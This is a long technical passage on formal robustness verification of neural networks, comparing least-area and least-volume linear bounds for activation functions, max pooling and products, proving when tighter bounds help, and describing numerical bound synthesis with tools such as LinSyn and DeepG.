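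DeepZ's lines are much looser here. It takes the smaller of σ′(l) and σ′(u) as the common slope, and draws the upper line through the right end of the graph and the lower line through the left. On [−1, 3.5], the slope is 0.028 and the area between the lines is 2.58, compared with 0.71 for the best pair. The main reason is that Singh and colleagues considered only pairs of lines that stay between σ(l) and σ(u). Their choice has the least area among those. Requiring the lines to be parallel matters much less, since the chord and the tangent parallel to it enclose 0.72. The restriction excludes that pair because the tangent rises to 1.13 at the right end.

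Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons. VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images, which they think is most likely due to the least-area lines. But the two programs differ in other ways. VeriNet also uses a linear-programming solver and can split neurons, and only DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding. For ReLU, VeriNet keeps the parallel lines of the earlier verifier it builds on instead of using the least-area pair.

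Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* by implementing several sets of lines in the same program. On MNIST, VeriNet's least-area lines gave a larger certified radius than those of DeepCert, a verifier from 2021, in 47 of 60 combinations of network and norm, but always by less than 2%. Nine of the 13 losses came from three six-layer networks, on which VeriNet's lines reduced the radius by up to 16%. The radii are averages over only ten images per network.

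Xiao and colleagues then proposed a verifier, Ti-Lin, which chooses its lines by VeriNet's procedure but replaces the midpoint of the interval with the pre-activation that the unperturbed image produces. This choice minimises the expected gap if that value is the mean of the pre-activations. It raised the radius by 8–21% over VeriNet's lines on the three six-layer networks. In all other tests, including those on CIFAR-10, the radius changed by less than 2% in either direction. Ti-Lin did better than Newise, whose lines are designed for networks with no negative weights, in 99 of 105 cases. The six exceptions were all sigmoid networks, tested on images in which each pixel could change by up to ε.

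### Products of two inputs

LSTM networks multiply the outputs of their gates by other values, and the attention layers of transformers multiply pairs of computed values. Let x range over [lₓ, uₓ] and y over [l_y, u_y]. Since (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) and (uₓ − x)(y − l_y) are never negative on this box, expanding them gives the two McCormick upper planes:

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y.

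Both McCormick upper planes have height (lₓl_y + uₓu_y)/2 at the centre of the box. The centre is halfway between the corners (lₓ, l_y) and (uₓ, u_y), so a plane's height there is the average of its heights at those corners. A sound upper plane must have heights of at least lₓl_y and uₓu_y at these corners, so it can't be lower than the McCormick planes at the centre. Both McCormick planes therefore have the least volume.

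Every weighted average of the two McCormick planes also has the least volume, and no other plane does. A least-volume plane must pass through the graph at the two corners just mentioned, which leaves one free parameter. Its gaps at the other two corners always add up to (uₓ − lₓ)(u_y − l_y). Each McCormick plane has the whole gap at one of these corners, and an average divides it between them. Any other choice of the parameter would make the gap at one corner negative, so the plane would not be sound.

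The two lower planes also tie, because both have height (lₓu_y + uₓl_y)/2 at the centre. For both upper and lower bounds, the average gap between the plane and the function is a quarter of the box's area, wherever the box is.

For example, suppose x is a gate's output in [0, 1] and y is in [−1, 1]. The two upper planes are x and 1 − x + y, and their equal mixture is (1 + y)/2. All three have height 0.5 at the centre. At the corner (1, −1), where the product xy is −1, the plane x is too high by 2 and the plane 1 − x + y is exact. At (0, 1), the plane x is exact and the plane 1 − x + y is too high by 2. The better choice depends on which corner the rest of the proof relies on, which the volume does not measure.

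An LSTM often multiplies the outputs of activation functions, as in σ(x)·tanh(y). A verifier can bound each activation first and then the product, or it can fit planes directly to the composite function. Xiao and colleagues credit POPQORN, a 2019 verifier for recurrent networks, with least-volume planes for the composite functions σ(x)·tanh(y) and x·σ(y).

Fitting a plane directly to the product can give a smaller volume than bounding each factor separately. For σ(x)·tanh(y) with x and y in [−1, 1], the least-volume upper plane has height 0.176 at the centre, the average of the function's values at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). If the verifier instead bounds σ and tanh by their least-area lines and substitutes these into the two upper McCormick planes, the heights at the centre are 0.194 and 0.219. The two planes tie before substitution but not after it, because they use different lines for σ. The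 plane with a positive coefficient for σ uses the upper line, and the plane with a negative coefficient uses the lower line.

### Max pooling

Max pooling returns the largest of several inputs, for example the four values in a 2-by-2 patch of an image. The function is convex, so its best lower plane touches the function at the centre of the box. Xiao and colleagues, who proved the centre rule for boxes while developing Ti-Lin, use the plane x_j, the input whose interval has the highest midpoint. ReLU's lower line is a special case, since ReLU is the maximum of z and 0. If two inputs tie for the highest midpoint, any weighted average of them gives the same volume.

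For the upper plane, start with two inputs and label them so that u₁ ≥ u₂. If l₁ ≥ u₂, x₁ is always the maximum, and the plane x₁ is exact. Otherwise, consider the opposite corners (u₁, l₂) and (l₁, u₂). The maximum is u₁ at one and u₂ at the other, so every sound plane has a height of at least (u₁ + u₂)/2 at the centre. The planes that achieve this height have the form

g = b + (u₁ − b)·(x₁ − l₁)/(u₁ − l₁) + (u₂ − b)·(x₂ − l₂)/(u₂ − l₂),

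where b is the height at the corner (l₁, l₂). Soundness at that corner requires b to be at least as large as both l₁ and l₂. At (u₁, u₂), the plane has height u₁ + u₂ − b, which must be at least u₁, so b can be at most u₂. The function is convex, so no other points need checking. Every b between the larger of l₁ and l₂ and the value u₂ gives a least-volume plane.

With more than two inputs, let x₁ and x₂ be the two with the highest upper ends. The same planes work if b is also at least the third-highest upper end.

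Ti-Lin uses the smallest allowed b. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced MaxLin, which uses the largest, b = u₂. Its upper plane then depends only on x₁ and never exceeds u₁, the highest value the function can take. Both verifiers use the same lower plane.

Suppose x₁ ranges over [0, 4] and x₂ over [1, 2]. Ti-Lin's upper plane is 0.75x₁ + x₂ and MaxLin's is 0.5x₁ + 2. Both have height 3 at the centre and a gap volume of 2.83, but they differ at two of the corners:

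| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Maximum | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

To support MaxLin, Xiao and colleagues measure the volume over a block of two layers. They assume that each pooled value is the output of a ReLU bounded above by its chord, and prove that MaxLin's upper plane then has the least volume as a function of the ReLUs' inputs. The chord has height u/2 at the midpoint of its interval. If the verifier's interval for the ReLU's output is [0, u], its midpoint is also u/2, and all the planes still tie. But if the ReLU's lower line is y = z, that interval can start below zero. Its midpoint is then below u/2, so planes with steeper slopes have more volume. MaxLin's plane has the least because its choice of b makes the slopes as small as possible.

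Experiments with both verifiers show larger effects than those for S-shaped functions. In the 2022 tests on networks with max pooling, Ti-Lin's certified radii were 37–236% larger than those of CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier, and 8–43% larger than DeepPoly's. These gains may not come from max pooling alone, because the verifiers probably also used different lines for ReLU in those tests. The 2022 and 2024 papers share 30 combinations of network and norm. CNN-Cert's radii are identical in all of them, but Ti-Lin's are much smaller in the later paper. On the four-layer MNIST network, with each pixel changing by up to ε, Ti-Lin's radius is 0.0257 in the first paper and 0.0184 in the second. In 25 of the 30 combinations, Ti-Lin's radius in the first paper is even larger than MaxLin's.

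Xiao and colleagues state that only the max-pooling planes differed in the 2024 tests. In those tests, Ti-Lin's radii were 19–69% larger than CNN-Cert's, which is good evidence for least-volume planes, though again from ten images per network. In a separate program, MaxLin also did better than DeepPoly on every network and better than 3DCertify on all but one. 3DCertify searches through many candidate planes and took up to five times as long as MaxLin.

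MaxLin's radii were larger than Ti-Lin's in every case, by 2–49%. The two verifiers' planes have equal volume on any box, so this improvement came entirely from a choice the volume criterion does not determine.

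## Why the best bound for one neuron need not be best for the network

A least-volume bound depends only on the activation function and its input box, but whether a proof succeeds also depends on the weights of the later layers, which combine the neurons' outputs. The network with two hidden neurons is small enough to show exactly what is lost by ignoring these weights.

### Changing one slope

In that network, x lies in [−1, 1.5], h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = x + 2 and y = h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 1.2. The true minimum of y is 0.2. Suppose the verifier uses the lower line h₁ ≥ ax, with a slope a between 0 and 1. Back-substitution then gives

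y ≥ ax − 0.5(x + 2) + 1.2 = (a − 0.5)x + 0.2.

If a is above 0.5, the right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.7 − a. If a is below 0.5, it is smallest at x = 1.5, where it equals 1.5a − 0.55.

| Slope a | Gap area below ReLU | Output bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.656 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.969 | −0.175 |
| 0 | 1.125 | −0.55 |

Slope 0.5 gives the exact minimum, although its gap area is 62.5% larger than the least possible. Any slope between about 0.37 and 0.7 proves the property, and the least-area slope is outside that range.

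Slope 0.5 works because the term −0.5·h₂ contributes −0.5x to the expression, and the lower line on h₁ cancels it.

If h₂ has weight −w and the constant is c, then y = h₁ − w·h₂ + c, and back-substitution gives (a − w)x + c − 2w. For w between 0 and 1, the best slope is a = w, which cancels x and leaves the true minimum, c − 2w. For larger w the best slope is 1, and for negative w it is 0; these slopes also give the exact minimum. Every slope from 0 to 1 is therefore best for some network, but the area rule always selects slope 1 because its calculation doesn't involve w. When w is between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is 1 − w below the true minimum.

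The rule can also fail on a range even when it succeeds on a larger one containing it. Take w = 1 and c = 2.2, so that y = ReLU(x) − x + 0.2, which is never below 0.2. On [−1, 1.5], the least-area slope is 1 and the verifier proves y ≥ 0.2. On [−1, 0.9], the midpoint is negative, so the rule switches to slope 0. Back-substitution then gives y ≥ 0.2 − x, which proves only that y ≥ −0.7.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) concludes that the tightness of linear bounds can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration.

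### A sigmoid network where the best choice is a mixture

The same thing happens with smooth activation functions. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022; not the Zhang who is first author of the CROWN paper) gives an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons, h₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂), each with the pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The printed results correspond to an output difference of y = 7h₁ − h₂, and the aim is to prove that y is positive. The true minimum of y is 0.33.

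| Lines for h₁ | Lines for h₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Least area | Least area | −0.08 |
| Tangents at the interval's ends | Tangents at the interval's ends | 0.16 |
| Tangents at the interval's ends | Least area | 0.31 |

(They print 0.177 for the second row, probably because they rounded the lines' coefficients.) The least-area lines fail, while lines that enclose much more area succeed. The mixture in the last row is the best possible choice.

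The reason is that y reaches its minimum at the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1. There, the pre-activation of h₁ is −2, the left end of its interval, so the lower line on h₁ should be exact at −2, as the tangent at that point is. The pre-activation of h₂ is 0, the midpoint of its interval. Since h₂ has a negative coefficient, its best upper line is the one with the lowest value at 0, which by the centre rule is the least-area line.

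Every network with one hidden layer has a best set of lines of this kind. Each line that the proof uses touches the activation function's envelope at the pre-activation produced by a worst-case input x*. The least-volume rule instead makes every line touch at the midpoint of the neuron's interval, which gives the right line when x* puts the neuron there, as with h₂. Touching at the right point isn't always enough. In the ReLU example, every line ax touches the function at x* = 0, so the line also needs a slope for which no other input gives a lower value.

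### What a tighter line guarantees

Local tightness guarantees a benefit only when one line is better than another over the whole interval. Lyu and colleagues call a sound lower line tighter than another if it lies strictly above the other everywhere inside the interval. The tighter line then dominates the other; for upper lines, the dominating line is the one below.

A dominating line would seem certain to help, and the argument for this goes through linear programming. The program has a variable for every input, pre-activation and neuron output. Its constraints are the network's affine equations, the two lines around each neuron, the pre-activation intervals and the input region, and it minimises y. Lyu and colleagues' Theorem 1, that back-substitution returns the optimum of this program, has three conditions:

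1. Each neuron has exactly one lower line and one upper line.
2. The program and back-substitution use the same lines.
3. The verifier uses the same lines in computing every interval as in the final pass. They call this condition self-consistency.

For one half of the theorem, back-substitution uses only inequalities that every solution of the program satisfies, so its result can't exceed the program's optimum. The other half requires a solution of the program in which y equals the output bound. We get one by running the input that minimizes the final linear expression forward through the network, replacing each neuron by whichever of its lines back-substitution used. This solution is valid only if every pre-activation stays within its interval, which self-consistency ensures.

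A tighter line removes solutions from the program and adds none, so the minimum cannot fall. This gives the guarantee for dominating lines, which is Lyu and colleagues' Theorem 2. The theorem also assumes self-consistency, and it covers the intermediate intervals as well as the final bound.

Fixing the intervals does not guarantee that tighter lines give tighter bounds. Lyu and colleagues report cases in which they gave looser ones, and the two-neuron network can show how this happens. Suppose its output y passes through another neuron, h₃ = ReLU(y), and the verifier used slope 0.5 for h₁ to find that y lies in [0.2, 0.95]. On that interval, h₃ ≥ y is an exact lower line. The flat line h₃ ≥ 0.2 is also sound and is never tighter than the exact line. But if the verifier uses slope 1 for h₁ in the final pass, the exact line gives only h₃ ≥ y ≥ −0.3, while the flat line gives h₃ ≥ 0.2 because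 it needs no further substitution.

The exact line did worse because the relaxed value of y, −0.3, lies outside the interval where that line is better. A line's height at z is a weighted sum of its heights at the two ends of the interval, with weights (u − z)/(u − l) for the left end and (z − l)/(u − l) for the right. Inside the interval, neither weight is negative, so raising either end never lowers the line at z. At −0.3, the weight of the right end is −2/3, so raising that end lowers the line there.

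*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves the corresponding guarantee for a simpler procedure, which carries linear bounds forward instead of substituting back to the input. For every neuron in a layer, the verifier stores two linear functions of the network's input and uses them to construct the next layer's functions. The proof differentiates the next layer's bounds with respect to a line's heights at the two ends of its interval, assuming that slopes are non-negative and that the lines in earlier layers stay the same. The proof needs no separate consistency condition because each interval comes from the same functions that the next step uses.

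Lyu and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that, if the slopes are fixed, changing the intercepts to move lines closer to the activation function never loosens the output bound. Every line should therefore touch the function, leaving only its slope to choose.

### Many lines remain

A least-volume bound is never dominated. For an upper bound, this means that no other sound plane lies on or below it everywhere in the box and strictly below it somewhere. If one did, the difference between the two planes would be a linear function that is never negative on the box and is positive somewhere. Such a function must be positive at the centre, so the other plane would be lower there and have less volume, which is a contradiction.

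The converse is false, since many other lines are undominated too. Kern and colleagues identify the range of slopes worth considering for an activation function of one input. Let a_max be the greatest slope of the function's concave envelope on [l, u]. Their Lemma 1 states that any sound upper line with slope greater than a_max lies above some sound line of slope a_max at every point of [l, u] except possibly l.

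If a line is steeper than every part of the envelope and we lower it until it touches, it can touch only at the left end. Rotating the line about that point until its slope is a_max lowers it everywhere to the right, and it remains sound because the envelope never rises faster than a_max. The same argument at the right end proves a second lemma, for slopes below the envelope's least slope. For lower lines, the convex envelope replaces the concave one.

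Dominance rules out no further slopes. If a line touches the envelope inside the interval, any sound line must be at least as high at that point, so no other line can dominate it. No line can dominate the tangents at the two ends either, because tilting one of them closer to the envelope would make it cross the envelope.

For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the slope of the concave envelope falls from 0.236 at the left end to 0.028 at the right. Every upper line that touches the envelope with a slope in this range is undominated, and the least-area rule selects the one with slope 0.173. Of the four upper lines compared earlier for this interval, only the constant 0.971 is dominated, because it lies above the tangent at the right end. Each of the other three gives the best output bound in some network. The convex envelope is the chord, so the chord is the only undominated lower line.

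The reverse is true for ReLU. When a neuron's input interval straddles zero, the chord is the only undominated upper line, but lower lines with any slope from 0 to 1 are undominated. A verifier for a ReLU network therefore has to choose a lower slope for each straddling neuron by some criterion other than dominance.

### Tightness measured at the output

A better measure would compare sets of lines by what can be proved about the network with them. Paulsen and Wang regarded this as the ideal but impractical to compute. Zhang, Wu and colleagues defined it formally. Each choice of lines gives every output a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the network's input. The choice is network-wise tightest if, for every output, no other choice gives a higher minimum for the lower bound or a lower maximum for the upper bound over the input region. Zhang and colleagues prove that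 anything verifiable with another choice is also verifiable with this one. If the correct label's lowest score exceeds another label's highest score under some lines, it also does so under the tightest lines, which make the first number at least as high and the second at least as low.

Computing this optimum is much harder than defining it, partly because the lines chosen for early neurons affect the intervals of later ones. In the two-neuron network, slope 1 for h₁ puts y in [−0.3, 0.95]. Since y can then be negative or positive, the verifier must relax a ReLU applied to it. Slope 0.5 puts y in [0.2, 0.95], where the ReLU is linear and the verifier can represent it exactly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that such losses of precision accumulate from layer to layer, which may be a particular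 problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

Back-substitution also multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Consider y = ReLU(ReLU(x)) for x in [−1, 1.5], with lower slopes a₁ for the inner function and a₂ for the outer one, and suppose both functions have the input interval [−1, 1.5]. Back-substitution gives y ≥ a₁a₂x, so the lower bound on the output is −a₁a₂. The choices (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 0, the true minimum, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives −0.25. The problem is therefore not convex, because in a convex problem the midpoint of two optimal solutions is also optimal. Lyu and colleagues prove that the optimisation is generally non-convex for networks with more than one hidden layer, even when the verifier optimises the bound on a single neuron. A search that improves the slopes step by step may therefore stop at a choice that is only locally optimal.

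Different outputs can also require different lines for the same neuron. The output h₁ − 0.5·h₂ requires slope 0.5 for h₁, while h₁ − 0.2·h₂ requires slope 0.2, so no single slope is exact for both. A verifier can give each output its own slopes and run back-substitution separately. But every hidden neuron's interval also comes from a lower and an upper bound computed by back-substitution, each with its own best slopes for all the earlier neurons. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 straddling ReLUs, there are 3,000 slopes to choose if all bounds share them, and 7.5 million if every intermediate bound is optimised separately, not counting those for the final outputs. Lyu and colleagues deliberately give up self-consistency to allow separate slopes, and so lose the guarantee that a dominating line always helps.

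### Two cases with a provable optimum

Zhang and colleagues find two kinds of sigmoid-like network whose network-wise optimum is computable. One is a network with a single hidden layer. Its pre-activation intervals follow from the input region, so they don't depend on any lines, and there are no products of slopes. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining problem as convex and solve it by gradient descent on the points where the lines touch the sigmoid. If the chord is sound on one side, they keep it and adjust only the tangent on the other.

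The convexity comes from how each line's intercept depends on its slope. For an upper line with slope a, the lowest sound intercept is the maximum of σ(z) − az over the interval. Each of these expressions is linear in a, so their maximum is convex in a. The highest sound intercept of a lower line is the minimum of the same expression, so it is concave in a. A lower bound on y adds lower lines with positive weights and upper lines with negative weights, so at every input x it is concave in the slopes. Its minimum over x is therefore also concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is global, so gradual improvement can find the best slopes.

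The other case allows any number of layers but restricts the signs of the weights. In the first layer, each input must have weights of the same sign to all the neurons, and every later weight must be non-negative. Changing an input then moves all the neurons in the same direction, so they all reach their minimum at one corner of the input box and their maximum at the opposite corner.

For these networks, Zhang and colleagues use an upper line that is exact at the right end of the interval and a lower line that is exact at the left end. In each case they choose the line with the least area that meets this condition, which is either the tangent at that end or the chord. They prove that these lines are network-wise tightest. In general, these lines don't have the least area among all valid bounds, because a line that must touch the activation function at an end usually can't also touch it at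 the midpoint.

This second result is of limited use, because interval arithmetic is already exact for each output of such a network. All the neurons can take their lowest values together, so adding those values gives the true minimum. For example, after Zhang and colleagues replace the three negative weights in their small network with positive ones, the optimal output range is [1.430, 10.570], which is 12 times the sigmoid's range on [−2, 2].

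Robustness also depends on differences between outputs, and subtracting one output from another usually introduces negative weights. The theorem then no longer applies, so lines that are exact at the ends lose their guarantee.

### How impractical the ideal is

Zhang and colleagues call the problem impractical for networks with two or more hidden layers, and say they know of no efficient algorithm for it. That is reasonable if the goal is a guaranteed optimum over all lines and intervals at once, but a verifier can benefit without reaching the optimum. A line of any slope is sound with a suitable intercept, so the verifier can start from least-area lines, improve the output bound by gradient descent, and stop at any time with a valid bound. Lyu and colleagues and Kern and colleagues both do this, and in many of their tests it proves more than fixed lines do.

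For ReLU networks with fixed intervals, even the optimum is within reach. The tightest convex region around a straddling ReLU is a triangle, with the chord above and the two lines 0 and z below. A linear program can keep both lower lines, but back-substitution with the best single slopes achieves the same value. Lyu and colleagues' theorem gives the reason for any particular set of lines, and duality extends it to the triangle:

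1. Consider the last hidden layer. For a neuron with a positive weight, the program makes the neuron's output as low as the triangle allows, which is max(0, z). This is the largest value of az over all slopes a from 0 to 1. For a neuron with a negative weight, the program uses the chord.
2. The program's value is therefore a minimum, over everything in the earlier layers, of a maximum over slopes. The expression inside is linear in the slopes when the earlier values are fixed, and linear in the earlier values when the slopes are fixed.
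3. For such expressions on bounded convex sets, the minimax theorem says that the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter. The slopes can therefore come first.
4. Once the slopes of the last layer are fixed, what remains is a linear expression in the layer before. Repeating the argument back to the input leaves a maximum, over all slopes, of the bound that back-substitution gives. ∎

Like Theorem 1, the argument requires each relaxed pre-activation to stay in its interval. This holds if the intervals are no narrower than those implied by the triangles in earlier layers. In the two-neuron network, the triangle and the single line with slope 0.5 both give y ≥ 0.2.

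Tightening an early interval can only help later layers, because a narrower interval gives a smaller triangle inside the old one. A verifier can therefore work forward through the network and solve two linear programs for each neuron, one for each end of its interval. With a separate set of slopes for every bound, this yields the best intervals that triangles can give, and then the best output bound. The number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but a practical network can have millions of neurons, and each program involves all the layers before it.

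Slope optimisation approaches the same value with less computation. It replaces the solver with repeated back-substitution, but it may stop short of the optimum.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues studied the limits of a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ. Each of these encloses every activation function in a convex region without considering the other neurons in the layer. The smallest such region lies between the function's convex and concave envelopes. A verifier in this family therefore can't prove a tighter bound than the optimum of the convex program that uses these smallest regions, however well it chooses its lines.

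The region is the triangle for ReLU, but for sigmoid and tanh its edges are partly curved, which makes the program convex but no longer linear. The minimax argument still applies because, at each point, a convex envelope equals the highest of the lines beneath it. Single lines with the best slopes therefore reach the limit for these functions too.

Some verifiers work with the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem instead of relaxing the activation functions. The dual replaces each equation of the network with a penalty, and any choice of penalties gives a sound lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from the dual equals the limit. Their result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling over separate patches, among other functions.

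In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), back-substitution gives a maximum of 3 instead of 2. Each neuron has only one undominated upper line. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, for a total of 3. No choice of slopes removes this gap, because it comes from treating the neurons separately.

To measure the gap in trained ReLU networks, Salman and colleagues solved the full series of linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of an earlier verifier by Wong and Kolter, which chooses slopes by a fixed rule and needs no solver. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. The exact solver had a time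 limit, so in two cases it gave only a range.

| Training | ε | Robust error (exact solver) | Upper bound, best single-neuron relaxation | Upper bound, fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.1–11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For verifiability | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

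Salman and colleagues conclude that even the best relaxation in the family fails to close the gap. This is clearly right for the first two networks, where the optimum certifies about ten percentage points more images than the fixed slopes but still leaves at least 12 points unproved for the adversarially trained network and 17 for the ordinary one. In the last row, however, the optimum removes nearly all the looseness, although the network is so easy to fool at this ε that the improvement has little practical value.

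They also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations that an attack could find, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack's perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii, even with the best relaxation. For networks trained for verifiability, the ratio was below 1.5. Part of each gap may be due to the attack, which is not guaranteed to find the smallest successful perturbation.

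Better slopes can therefore tighten a verifier's bound only as far as the single-neuron limit. To get a tighter bound than that, the verifier has to split the problem into cases or relax several neurons jointly to account for which combinations of their values can occur.

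## Computing least-volume bounds for arbitrary functions, and what they gain in tests

The centre rule gives explicit bounds for ReLU and the sigmoid because their envelopes are simple. Newer activation functions have more complicated shapes. Swish is z·sigmoid(z), and GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both are convex near zero and concave further out on either side, so one interval can contain a convex region between two concave ones. Deriving the best lines by hand for every such function takes expertise. A program can instead break the function into simpler ones that already have bounds, or compute a nearly least-volume bound for the whole function numerically.

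### Bounding a function in pieces

AutoLiRPA, a general verification framework based on back-substitution, takes the first approach for functions it has no ready-made bounds for. Paulsen and Wang illustrate this with Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]:

1. Bound the sigmoid on this interval, which gives 0.11z + 0.35 ≤ sigmoid(z) ≤ 0.22z + 0.51.
2. Treat Swish as a product xy, where x = z lies in [−1.5, 5.5] and y = sigmoid(z) lies in about [0.18, 1], and bound the product by McCormick planes. The lower plane is 0.18x − 1.5y + 0.27.
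3. Substitute the lines from step 1. Since y has a negative coefficient in the lower plane, its upper line applies, and the result is −0.15z − 0.495.

The same procedure gives the upper line 0.825z + 0.96. Apart from rounding, this is the chord, which is already the least-area upper line. The lower line is very loose. At z = 5.5 its height is −1.32, while Swish equals 5.48.

Most of this gap comes from step 2. The McCormick planes must be valid for every x and y in their box, although Swish only uses pairs where y is the sigmoid of x. The lower plane's gap is (x + 1.5)(y − 0.18), which is largest when x and y are both at their maximum. Swish almost reaches that corner at z = 5.5, where the gap from this plane alone is 5.7.

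The closed form gives the area between two lines as the width of the interval times the difference between their heights at its centre, here z = 2. For AutoLiRPA's lines this is 7 × (2.61 + 0.795), or 23.8. The best lower line for Swish as a whole passes through the right end of the graph and touches the curve at about z = 1.66. Its height at the centre is 1.76, so the area between it and the chord is 5.9. With the other McCormick lower plane, AutoLiRPA's area would still have been about 20.

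### Sampling and then correcting

The numerical methods solve a linear program that requires the plane to be sound only at a finite sample of points, then move the plane far enough to make it sound everywhere.

This approach was used on images before it was used on activation functions. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied it to images that an adversary may rotate, shift or rescale. Each pixel's brightness is then a complicated function of the rotation angle and the other parameters, and their program DeepG bounds that function by two planes before a verifier analyses the network. In one example, the only parameter is an angle φ between 0 and π/4. DeepG evaluates the brightness at five random angles and finds the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ. It then finds that the line exceeds the true brightness by at most 0.08, with a tolerance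 of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.1 to get the sound bound 0.97 − 0.9φ.

To find the largest violation, DeepG repeatedly divides the parameter box and uses a bound on the gradient to compute an upper limit on the violation in each part. It stops when the highest of these limits is within the tolerance of the largest violation found. Balunović and colleagues prove that the volume approaches the optimum, up to this tolerance, as the number of random samples grows.

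LinSyn adapts the method to any activation function that its solver can evaluate, including functions of several inputs. To compute an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample the function at evenly spaced points in the input box.
2. Use a linear-programming solver to find the plane with the least volume that lies on or above the function at every sample. The objective is the exact closed form, whereas DeepG averages the gap over its random samples.
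3. Estimate the plane's lowest gap g(z) − σ(z) over the box with a local optimiser, which starts from the worst of a set of sampled points. If the gap is negative, the plane must rise by at least that much.
4. Raise the plane by the estimated amount plus a margin of about one millionth.
5. Ask the solver dReal to prove that the raised plane is sound. If the proof fails, raise the plane by another millionth and try again.

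The local optimiser can miss the lowest point, so soundness depends entirely on step 5. dReal looks for a point in the box where the gap is at most a small number δ. It uses interval arithmetic to exclude parts of the box and divides the remaining parts further. If it excludes the whole box, the plane is sound. If a part becomes too small to divide, dReal returns it as a possible violation, though it may not contain one. A plane that exactly touches the function would therefore fail the check, which is one reason for the margin. Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷ and report that the whole process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. They found that solving for a sound least-volume plane in one step was very slow.

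### The sigmoid example in full

The earlier sigmoid example on [−1, 3.5] has samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. For an upper line c₁z + c₀, the linear program is to minimise 5.625c₁ + 4.5c₀ subject to

−c₁ + c₀ ≥ 0.269

0.25c₁ + c₀ ≥ 0.562

1.5c₁ + c₀ ≥ 0.818

2.75c₁ + c₀ ≥ 0.940.

Dividing the objective by 4.5 gives 1.25c₁ + c₀, the height of the line at the centre. The centre lies four fifths of the way from the sample at 0.25 to the one at 1.5, so any line that satisfies the second and third constraints is at least 0.2 × 0.562 + 0.8 × 0.818 = 0.766 high there. The line through those two samples, 0.204z + 0.511, achieves this minimum and also satisfies the other two constraints.

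The misprinted multiplier, 6.625, would give the same line, because it moves the point where the program minimises the height from 1.25 to 1.47, which is still between the same two samples. So the misprint doesn't explain why Paulsen and Wang's printed solution is different.

The sigmoid is concave between 0.25 and 1.5, so it lies above the line joining the two samples between those points. The difference is largest, 0.016, at z = 0.914, where the sigmoid has the same slope as the line, 0.204. Raising the line by 0.016 makes it the tangent at 0.914, whereas the exact optimum is the tangent at the centre.

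More samples would quickly reduce this error. If neighbouring samples are a distance h apart and the second derivative is never larger than M in absolute value, a line above both samples can fall below the function between them by at most Mh²/8. For the sigmoid, M is 0.096. With h = 1.25, the limit is 0.019, close to the actual 0.016. With 100 equal gaps across the interval, it is less than 0.00003.

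The position of the samples matters too. None of the four is at the right end of the interval, which makes the lower line looser but not the upper one. The linear program would choose the chord from −1 to 2.75, which exceeds the sigmoid by 0.103 at z = 3.5. After the correction, the lower line would be 0.179z + 0.345, with a gap area of 0.66 instead of the optimal 0.43. Adding a sample at 3.5 would give the optimal chord immediately.

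### Learning the bounds in advance

LinSyn has to run its solvers for every neuron and every new interval. *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) moves this work to a preparatory stage that runs once for each activation function. This stage produces formulas that turn any interval [l, u] within [−10, 10] into a pair of lines.

1. Treat each interval as a point (l, u) in the plane, and divide the plane into squares with side 0.25.
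2. For each square, test a sample of its intervals to see whether the chord appears to be a sound upper bound. If it does for more than half of them, use the chord throughout the square. Otherwise, use a tangent.
3. For each square that uses tangents, find nearly least-area lines for many intervals by sampling and linear programming, and record where the function has the same slope as each line. Discard an example if the tangent there differs from the line by more than 0.01 in its intercept.
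4. Train a model to predict the tangent point from l and u. The candidates are a linear formula and a neural network with 50 hidden neurons, and the one with the smaller average error is kept.
5. For the whole square, bound the largest amount by which any predicted line could fall below the function. Add this amount to the intercept of every line from that square.

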